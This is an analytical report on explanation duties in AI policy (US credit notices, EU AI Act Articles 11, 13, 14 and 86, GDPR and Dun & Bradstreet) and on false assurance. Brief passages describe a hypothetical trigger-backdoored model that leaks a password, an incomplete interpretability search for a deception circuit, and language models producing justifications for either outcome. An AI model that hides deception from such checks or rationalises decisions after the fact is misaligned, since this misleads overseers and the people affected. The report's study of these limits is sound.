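# Interpretability and explainability requirements in AI policy and the risk of false assurance

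## What do explainability and interpretability mean in AI policy, and how could requiring them mislead?

Laws, technical standards and government plans call for artificial intelligence systems to be explainable and interpretable. Explainability is the extent to which someone can accurately tell a given audience why a system behaved as it did. Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or what its output means. Such requirements predate today's AI. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 obliges lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Legislators have since written similar duties for other automated decisions about people, and governments now also hope to understand the internals of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The usual rationale is that people who can see why a system acts as it does will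 notice when it goes wrong. That works only if the explanation is accurate and somebody can use it, but an organisation can often meet the requirement even when neither is true.

### A list of reasons

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and the network rejects a woman who recently changed jobs. A second program analyzes the network's output and lists four reasons, including "short time in present job" and "high card balances", which the bank sends to her. An examiner from the bank's regulator later finds a specific, readable list for every refusal and records that the bank understands its model.

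The examiner has learned that the second program runs, but nothing in the file shows whether those four factors drove the score. Even a correct entry can hide what a supervisor most needs to know. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). "Short time in present job" might be such a proxy.

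In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, acknowledged that some "black-box" models make it hard or impossible to identify the specific reasons for a refusal accurately, but held that lenders must give those reasons anyway. The Bureau withdrew its circulars on the subject in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. An older CFPB post, *Providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, pointed lenders to some flexibility in the rules, which do not require them to describe how or why a listed factor counted against the applicant. A bank with an opaque model therefore has a strong incentive to give reasons that appear to meet the requirements, even if they may not be accurate.

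### Why a trained network comes without reasons

Expert systems, the first commercially successful AI programs, ran on rules and facts that people could read. If such a program refused an applicant under a rule excluding anyone whose debts exceeded 40% of income, people could read the actual reason for the refusal. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) traces present worries about opacity to the neural networks that have since become dominant.

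A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a transformed total to the next layer. The training program runs past loans through the network, compares each prediction with what the borrower did, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the predictions may be excellent, but nobody has written a rule or labelled a weight at any stage. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." If the bank's network has anything like a concept of unstable income, it is probably spread across many units that are also used in other calculations.

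The bank could publish every weight in its model, but that complete description would be of no use to the applicant. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) observe in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that, outside exceptional cases, only the full model completely describes its own mechanism, and that an explanation that left nothing out could replace the model. An explanation short enough to put in a letter therefore omits part of how the model works.

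A developer can avoid the problem by choosing an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough that people can see from its structure how it reaches decisions. Examples include a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments, and a decision tree small enough for a reader to take in as a whole (*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, 2022). Such a model may still need explaining to the public. Gyevnar and colleagues note that the weights of even a simple linear formula will probably mean nothing to a layperson.

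A developer who keeps the complex model can add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. LIME, a popular method, runs the model on slightly altered copies of an application and fits a much simpler model to the results. In examples from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a borrower learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection or, in the "counterfactual" style, that the bank would have approved the same application from someone aged 50 or younger. Because applicants can't change their age, some tools look for changes they could make, such as cancelling a credit card.

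Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that reveals a password whenever a certain trigger precedes the request. The researcher scrambles the input, then restores the original activity of one layer at a time to see which layer makes the model reveal the password again. The field is so young that its researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

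### Faithfulness

The examiner needed to know how faithful the bank's list was. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, divide faithfulness into parts. A faithful list names only factors that influenced the output, omits only factors that did not, and covers the model's full rationale. Faithfulness does not imply fairness, because a faithful explanation of a model that penalises a protected group would show the penalty.

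A list can be fluent and persuasive without any of this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore separates faithfulness from plausibility. It adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. One proxy is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly changed input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should do this, and reports that language models' explanations of their own answers do. So an explanation can be informative even when it is far from complete, but the examiner in the example did not test whether the one he received was.

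Even a faithful list leaves a gap between the model and the world. The applicant will read "short time in present job" as a judgement on her reliability. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show why accurate predictions cannot support that reading. Write *o* for everything the bank records, repayments included, and *z* for a hidden attribute such as reliability. Any assumption *q(z | o)* about how the hidden attribute relates to the records gives a joint distribution:

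*p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)*

Summing over *z* gives the same distribution of records, *p(o)*, whichever assumption one starts from. Suppose 20 of 100 past borrowers with new jobs defaulted. They may have been careless, or their employers may have laid them off. If the bank recorded nothing that separates these explanations, its data look the same under both, and ten thousand more records of the same kind will not help tell them apart. The model could predict defaults very well whichever explanation is true.

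### Four requests under similar words

The examiner also accepted a text written for the applicant as evidence for a supervisor. Policy vocabulary makes this mistake easy. Chung and colleagues call "explainability" a catch-all phrase in legislative texts. Gyevnar and colleagues find that computer scientists tend to treat the related term "transparency" as a property of the algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a means of holding someone to account. Standards bodies have their own definitions.

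Policymakers use the same words to ask for four different things. Sovrano and colleagues find three of them in the EU's AI Act, which distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The fourth appears in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025.

| What the text asks for | Who receives it | What it should let them do | Example |
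|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the affected person | The refused applicant | Correct an error or contest the decision | US credit law; AI Act, Article 86 |
| Outputs an operator can interpret | The deployer's staff | Decide when to rely on the system and when to overrule it | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 |
| Documentation for an authority | Regulators and auditors | Check the design, its testing and its known limits | AI Act, Article 11 |
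| Research into model internals | Scientists, developers, government | Find out how such systems work at all | The Action Plan's call for interpretability "breakthroughs" |

Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A two-line reason may be enough for an applicant but of almost no use to an auditor, and a long technical file may satisfy the auditor without helping a loan officer judge when to distrust a score. Research differs even more from the rest, because a government that funds a search for breakthroughs is conceding that it does not yet have them. The Action Plan, as quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), describes the inner workings of frontier systems as poorly understood. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the call for investment to the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in national security. A legal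 duty to explain assumes that somebody can already explain the system, which is a safe assumption for a scorecard but not for a frontier model.

### False assurance

A requirement or a piece of evidence creates false assurance when it makes people more confident than the evidence warrants. The test is whether compliance raises confidence more than it raises the chance of finding or preventing a fault.

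Suppose the examiner thought the bank's model was 60% likely to be sound before opening the files, and 90% likely afterwards. The same software would have produced equally tidy lists for a faulty model, so the lists did not justify any of the 30-point increase, and all of it is false assurance. If the examiner had changed some applications and confirmed that the scores moved as the lists implied, part of the increase would have been justified. The test for false assurance does not require a safeguard to be perfect, because a weak check does no harm when people place only a little confidence in it.

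Compliance can even make faults less likely to be caught, if people become less careful because an explanation is present. Chung and colleagues cite user studies in which explanations increased trust and led people to decide faster. They also cite a 2021 fraud-detection study in which, by their account, three common explanation tools substantially reduced human analysts' accuracy. That study is one experiment on one task, so it shows that the effect can happen, but not how often.

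False assurance can arise when an organisation treats compliance as box-ticking and meets the wording of a requirement without serving its purpose. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". Gyevnar and colleagues cite the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who warned of the "illusion of a legal right", in which the law might allow poor automated decisions as long as the affected person gets some explanation, even one that doesn't help them challenge the outcome. In such cases a better explanation may well have been available, but the organisation had no reason to provide it. Tighter drafting and enforcement can help.

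Enforcement does much less about the other way a requirement can mislead. Even when everyone acts in good faith, it can give the impression that a system can be inspected when it cannot. Chung and colleagues argue that regulators treat explainability as a matter of implementation when it is an unsolved research problem. Barez and colleagues give an equivalent example for model internals, in which a team reports finding no circuit for deception (a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation) but analyzed only 30% of the model's computations. If such a circuit exists and is equally likely to be anywhere, the team has at least a 70% chance of missing it. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state their coverage and claim only that they found nothing within it. The 30% is hypothetical, and in practice researchers may struggle to estimate coverage at all.

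Careful explanations can also turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained the algorithm that neural networks had learned for a family of mathematical operations. A second team judged that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were inadequate. A regulator who had certified the first explanation would have had no way of knowing that it was incomplete.

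### The case for imperfect explanations

Defenders of these duties can accept most of this and still want them. They argue that a duty to explain has much of its effect before and after the explanation is given. Beforehand, it discourages careless use. Chung and colleagues, though sceptical, praise the US credit rule as a clear line that is effective within its narrow scope, because it rules out any model whose main factors the lender cannot isolate. Górski, who thinks technical explanations often fail consumers, also holds that organisations have much less motive to work on explainability without legal pressure.

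Afterwards, the explanation gives people something to contest. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) makes this case for applicants with sparse credit histories, whom lenders increasingly assess on unconventional data that may mislead. Colorado has passed a law with a similar aim. From January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Campaigners worry more about missing reasons than misleading ones. In November 2026, the group Better Markets complained that a federal bank regulator's AI guidance neglects the risk of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, NJTODAY.NEWS reports in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance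 for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

This argument is strong for one kind of fault, an error in the applicant's record. A woman whose letter lists "high card balances" when she has no credit card can get the record corrected, however little anyone understands the network, and that is a real gain under the test for false assurance. She is in a much weaker position if every entry is true and the fault lies in how the model combined them, because she has only her own letter and nothing to compare it with. The argument is weaker still for frontier models, because no member of the public can check a developer's statement that it looked inside a model and found nothing dangerous.

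## What does EU law require to be explained?

Two EU laws govern explanations of automated decisions about people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives individuals rights over the use of their personal data. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as product-safety law regulates lifts and toys. It bans some systems outright and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with the changes marked.

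Annex III of the Act lists the areas in which stand-alone systems count as high-risk, including recruitment. Suppose a software company sells an employer a system that scores CVs from 0 to 100. The employer interviews everyone who scores above 60 and rejects an applicant who scores 38. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the applicant is an affected person. None of them knows that the model in effect deducts 30 points for a career gap of more than a year.

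### The provider's file

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and "notified bodies", the outside organisations that certify some products. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, what the system optimises for, "the relevance of the different parameters", signed test reports, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

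For the CV screener, the file might state that the model uses employment history, education and skills to estimate how likely past recruiters would have been to shortlist a candidate. The provider could write this truthfully without knowing how the model treats a career gap.

An outsider will not normally read the file before the system goes on sale. For most systems in Annex III, the provider examines its own documentation and declares that the system complies. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the legislature's reasons for the 2026 amendments, indicates that outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems on that list. An authority can ask for the file later, and a company that responds with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

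### What the employer must be able to interpret

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must include two further items on explanation, but only "where applicable": a description of the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output. A provider whose system has no explanation feature could argue that it has no such technical capabilities to describe.

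Under Article 13, the employer in the example therefore receives a manual, but the applicant receives nothing. The manual might explain that a score of 38 puts a candidate in the bottom third, that the score is less reliable for people changing careers, and that a side panel shows the main factors behind each score.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), interpret the system's output correctly and override it. The clause on interpretation refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", so the standard depends on which tools exist. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

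So a recruiter must be able to see the 38, open the CV and invite the applicant anyway. The Act doesn't oblige the recruiter to open any particular CV. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### The applicant's right to reasons

Article 86 is the only provision of the AI Act that gives a person affected by a decision a right to have it explained. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

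The exceptions are broad. The article does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure. Nor does it cover AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, because those systems qualify as high-risk through a different annex. EU or national law can add further exceptions, and the right does not apply where another EU law already provides it.

The employer might reply to the applicant that its software compared her CV with the job description, that a recruiter reviewed the result, and that the main elements were her employment history and skills. This reply is clear, and the employer could argue that it is meaningful, but it would not help her discover the deduction for career gaps. The employer may not be able to do much better, because the provider holds the model. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to duties in its own chapter of the Act, which does not include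 Article 86. No article expressly requires the provider to give the employer the information it needs for this reply.

Article 86 is also weakly enforced. The Act's list of breaches that attract fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes the duties of providers under Articles 11, 13 and 14 and those of deployers under Article 26. It omits Article 86, so each member state sets its own penalty for failing to explain a decision. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, among others, but does not mention Article 86. The European consumer federation BEUC warned in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without guidelines the right "risks becoming a purely formal obligation". There is some national guidance, such as the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which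 an Austrian ministry commissioned and which covers how companies should respond to a request.

### No threshold and no method

None of these four articles specifies an explanation method or sets a minimum level of faithfulness. Articles 13 and 15 do require the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. The CV screener's manual must therefore state how well its scores perform, but it need not state how often the factors in the side panel actually influenced the score.

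A strict regulator could still rely on two provisions. Article 13 requires the information in the instructions to be "complete, correct and clear", so a provider may be in breach if its manual promises the true reasons for an output but its explanation panel is misleading. Annex IV requires the provider to document the metrics it used to measure compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. But the provider chooses the metric and the pass mark, although European harmonised standards may eventually narrow that choice.

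There is a reasonable case for leaving the law this open. A statute that named a particular method, such as LIME, would have tied companies to it long after researchers had found something better. The same wording must also suit both a ten-line scorecard and a large neural network. But this openness lets a provider try several explanation tools and ship the one whose output reads best, and the authority has no numerical standard for judging the result.

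### The dispute over the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the applicant's rights depend on how much a human contributed to the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is most likely the employer.

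If the software rejects everyone below 60 without human involvement, these articles apply. It is less clear whether they apply when a recruiter approves every rejection but always follows the score. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. That reasoning could extend to a vendor's score that an employer follows in the same way. If the recruiter really weighs the CV, the GDPR right does not apply and the applicant has to rely on Article 86.

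For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in Article 15 or Article 22, and recitals give a law's reasons but aren't binding on their own. On a narrow reading, a company could satisfy Article 15 by giving every customer the same general description of its system. Others argued that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom BEUC quotes, argued in 2019 that how much a person needs to see depends on the underlying right. Someone with a right to correction, for example, needs to see the errors.

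### A €10 phone contract

The CJEU largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and declined to add more, citing trade secrecy. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough. The Vienna city authorities, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had sent her nothing further.

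When she challenged that decision, a second court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, even though the actual profiling had led the operator to turn her down. The court saw "clear indications" that the company's account was contrary to the facts, and asked the CJEU what Article 15 required.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed account of every step is intelligible enough to satisfy this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The Court suggested that in a case like this one it might be enough to tell the person the extent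 to which a change in her data would have led to a different result.

For the CV screener, that could produce a useful letter saying, "Without the gap in your employment, you would have scored 68, and we would have interviewed you." Anyone with access to the model can test this by editing the CV and running it again. The letter would also be the first document in the example to reveal the career-gap deduction, though it would not show how often the deduction affects parents or people who have been ill.

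The Court held that a controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. Because this decision must be made case by case, the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would put a business secret at risk.

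Of the wording in these texts, the phrase "actually applied" comes closest to requiring that explanations be faithful, but the judgment gives no test for it. The Vienna court's expert had proposed that the company disclose the factors, the formula and the customer's values, along with a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the account was true. The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for a person to verify it. The CJEU did not grant that right. It pointed to the separate right to check that one's personal data are correct, and required the company to explain how it had reached the actual result. Other people's scores would go to the authority or court, which would decide whether to pass them on.

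The discrepancy came to light because the explanation the customer received contradicted the refusal. If the company had instead sent a plausible list of weaknesses, true or not, she would have had no reason to suspect it.

BEUC argues that the judgment should also govern Article 86 of the AI Act, because both texts use the word "meaningful" and serve similar purposes. That is a sensible prediction, although the Court interpreted only the GDPR. BEUC also wants the explanation to let people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or poor validation. Article 86 covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so this is closer to a proposal for reform than an interpretation of the current text.

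### Did Article 86 move with the other dates?

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The legislature said it postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities.

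The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11, 13, 14 and 26. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. The general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the Commission's website, marks no change. As the law is written, therefore, the right has applied since August 2026.

Other provisions leave Article 86 with little to apply to. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed, so the employer can argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which has not been postponed.

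Article 111(2) is a harder obstacle for the applicant. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the start date only if the design later changes significantly, and "operators" includes deployers. Every CV screener in use today is already on the market. Read literally, the exemption suspends the applicant's right for now, and would continue to do so after December 2027 if the employer kept using an old system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes. The recital on this exemption describes it mainly as relief for providers, so the applicant has some room to argue that it should not defeat an individual's right. The question is open, but she could not safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

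For the CV screener the duties and dates come out as follows.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11) | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| Interpretable output and instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider designs for it, deployer staffs it | The deployer's overseers | 2 December 2027 |
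| Notice that a high-risk system is in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Applicant | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Applicant | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Meaningful information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Controller | Applicant, if the decision was solely automated | Already applies |

Because the notice duty has been delayed, the AI Act does not yet oblige the employer to tell the applicant that a system scored her. She may therefore never think to ask for an explanation, even if Article 86 already obliges the employer to give one.

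### Article 13 as others describe it

Several accounts of Article 13 overstate the protection it gives applicants. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, writes that it requires high-risk systems in hiring, credit and medicine to provide justifications sufficient to understand and contest decisions. Article 13 doesn't mention contesting decisions, and it requires systems to be understandable only to deployers. The description fits the GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet*, much better.

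Veldanda's experiment shows why a duty to supply justifications would be weak protection in any case. Five language models were asked to justify an outcome that was already fixed, such as the rejection of a job candidate, and then to justify the opposite outcome on the same facts. Apart from four failed requests, the models justified both. An employer could generate a courteous, specific rejection letter in the same way, and the letter would contain no evidence of why the screener gave a score of 38.

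Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, goes further. The paper states that enforcement of Article 13 began on 2 August 2026 and that systems must now explain individual decisions on demand to a regulator or an affected person. Both statements are wrong, although a later passage of the same paper describes the article correctly. Pathak then offers a score for measuring compliance. Each explanation receives a quality mark:

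*Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability*

Confidence reflects how much of the prediction the top few factors account for. Agreement is how similarly LIME and SHAP, another popular explanation method, rank the factors. Stability is how consistent explanations for similar decisions remain over time. The final score is the share of sampled decisions for which no available method reaches a chosen threshold. Pathak equates a score of zero with "full governance compliance".

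The AI Act contains no such threshold. The paper's case study is a fraud detector, and Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring, so Article 13 probably wouldn't apply to it. The components are still worth tracking because disagreement between two methods is a warning sign, but agreement proves much less. Both methods might consistently rank "employment history" first for the CV screener, and the score could be perfect even though nobody had noticed the deduction for career gaps.

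Commercial guides make a related mistake. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, Article 13 requires providers to supply the information that a deployer needs to construct an explanation for the person affected. Article 13 actually ties transparency to other duties, though such a rule would be sensible. A vendor's page, tesnortrail.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, advertises explanation narratives with evidence that customers can verify through cryptographic proofs. Such a proof can show that nobody altered a record after the software made it, but not that the record was a faithful account of the decision.

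These misreadings can do some good, because a provider that believes it must satisfy rejected applicants may build a better explanation tool than the law requires. But they also create false assurance, even before anyone has produced a misleading explanation. A trade union that learns the CV screener "complies with Article 13" may conclude that rejected members can find out why and object. The union is then more confident because of a check that no authority has a duty to make. The employer may draw the same conclusion and ask the provider for nothing more, until the applicant requests the reasons for her rejection and the employer finds that the manual explains only what a score of 38 means. The evidence here is two papers by independent researchers and a few commercial pages, so the number of employers and regulators who share the misreading is unknown.

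## What have mandatory reasons for credit refusals achieved?

For about fifty years, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. No other explanation requirement has been tested for longer. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and from Regulation B, which implements the Act. Unlike the EU's AI Act, these rules specify which reasons are inadequate.

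### What a refused applicant receives

In the earlier example, a bank turned a woman down soon after she changed jobs. Under the regulation, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the bank has 30 days from her completed application to notify her in writing. The letter must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. A bank can therefore lawfully send a refusal without any reasons, and only the applicants who ask will learn more. Businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue always have to ask for the reasons.

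Creditors must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The regulation sets no number, but the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The regulation and its commentary also distinguish acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones.

| What the lender writes | Enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No | Regulation B names this answer as insufficient |
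| "Our internal policies" | No | Regulation B names this one too |
| "We used a credit report" | No | The lender must name what counted in the report, such as overdue debts |
| The factors that lowered her credit-bureau score | No | They explain the bureau's score, and the lender must explain its own decision |
| "Application incomplete", when the lender had enough data to decide | No | The missing information was not the reason |
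| "Length of residence" | Yes | The lender need not add that the period was too short |
| "Age of automobile" | Yes, if the system scored it | The link to repayment need not be clear to the applicant |

The commentary also effectively requires the reasons to be faithful, though it doesn't use that term. They must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal factor.

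### From a score to a reason code

A lender's software typically stores a short reason code for each factor and replaces it with a stock phrase when it prints the refusal letter. The hard part is choosing which reasons to print. Suppose a bank uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 180, and an applicant scores 140. She gets 20 points for time in her job, 35 for card balances, 60 for her payment record and 25 for length of residence.

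Under the commentary, the bank may compare her, factor by factor, with the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those applicants average 45, 55, 62 and 20 points on the same factors. She falls short by 25 points on time in job, 20 on card balances and only 2 on payment record, and she beats the average on residence. The bank therefore prints the codes for time in job and card balances. It may instead compare her with the average of all applicants, which can produce a different principal reason for the same refusal, or use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

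A neural network doesn't award points factor by factor, so the bank has to add a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The bank then prints codes for the inputs that lowered the score most. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by two UK regulators in which SHAP was among the most widely used explanation methods at financial firms. Half of the surveyed firms only partly understood the AI they used, because they had bought it from someone else.

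The "substantially similar" standard does little to constrain the bank here. The accepted methods need a score for each factor, and the network doesn't produce one, so the bank has no independent result to check SHAP's ranking against. Someone must also decide which phrase to print for each input. If the network uses forty inputs about card use, the bank may print "high card balances" for all of them, including one that records how often the applicant withdraws cash at night.

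### Twenty-three boxes

Regulation B gives lenders ready-made phrases for explaining a refusal. Form C-1, the first sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has tick-boxes for 23 reasons, from "credit application incomplete" to "value or type of collateral not sufficient", followed by a blank for "other". A lender that uses the form properly satisfies the duty to state reasons, so cautious lenders have a motive to stay within the list. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, offers them a template, the *Adverse Action Form*, that repeats the wording of another of the appendix's samples.

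Under the appendix, a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, a lender that counts only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not the broader "insufficient credit references" on the form.

Lenders are more tempted to tick the nearest box on a sample form when their model uses unusual data. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that refuses an applicant because of her profession. The nearest box on Form C-1 is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The Bureau thought that giving this reason would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it affects future earnings. The regulation does contain a better phrase, "type of occupation", but it appears on Form C-3, a sample for lenders that use credit scoring.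 A lender working from C-1 would have to write it in.

In the circular's other example, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops. The lender would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop. Lenders were using such data long before the recent wave of AI. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

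### The status of the Bureau's circulars

The Bureau withdrew both the 2023 circular and its 2022 predecessor on 12 May 2025 through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The National Consumer Law Center, a group that supports consumer lawyers, counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, including these two (NCLC (2025)). The Bureau said it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but its page for the 2023 circular now contains only the words "Content has been archived".

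The withdrawal changed little in law. The CFPB said in its circulars that they imposed no legal requirements on lenders, and the main points of the 2023 circular repeat Regulation B. The regulation's appendix still bars lenders from simply ticking the closest listed reason when it isn't the real one, and its commentary still requires the stated reasons to be accurate. The withdrawal removed the guidance that applied these rules to newer models, including the two examples and the plain statement in the 2022 circular that a complex algorithm is no excuse. A lender could now reopen that argument, although Regulation B contains no exception for models that nobody understands.

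The practical effect may be larger. In the same notice, the Bureau said it would reduce enforcement to what statutes require and give low priority to pursuing firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can still bring cases, and the NCLC advises lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in private lawsuits. But a lender that simply ticks the closest reason on a checklist has less to fear from the Bureau than in 2023.

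### What applicants gain

The 2023 circular said the notices should help prevent and expose discrimination, and should teach applicants enough to correct mistakes or improve their credit. The Bureau cited a 1983 appeals-court ruling and a 1976 Senate report in support of the second purpose. It gave no figures on how many notices are accurate, how many readers understand them, or how many people later obtain a loan because of them. The regulation's section on notices does not require lenders to collect such figures. A lender's files can show that the notices went out on time, but this measures compliance rather than the notices' effects.

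The Bureau's case for the notices thus rests on their design, which suggests modest benefits. An applicant who reads "length of residence" learns which factor counted against her, but not how far she fell short. Regulation B does not require a counterfactual explanation, which would state how much longer she needed to have lived at her address to be approved.

Correcting errors depends heavily on a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It requires a lender that relied on a credit report to identify the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything inaccurate. The sample forms put these rights in the same letter as the reasons. If a refused applicant finds someone else's unpaid debt on her report, the reasons may have prompted her to look, but the free copy let her find it. A study would therefore have to separate the effect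 of the reasons from that of the free copy before attributing any corrections to the reasons. The simplest test would be to send some applicants both specific reasons and the credit-report notice, send others only the notice, and compare how many corrected an error and later obtained credit.

### Supervisors and models that resist explanation

Bank supervisors deal with the same opaque models, but their concern is that a faulty model could lose the bank money. They address this through "model risk management", the procedures by which a bank approves, tests and retires its models. Recent documents allow other safeguards when a model cannot be fully explained.

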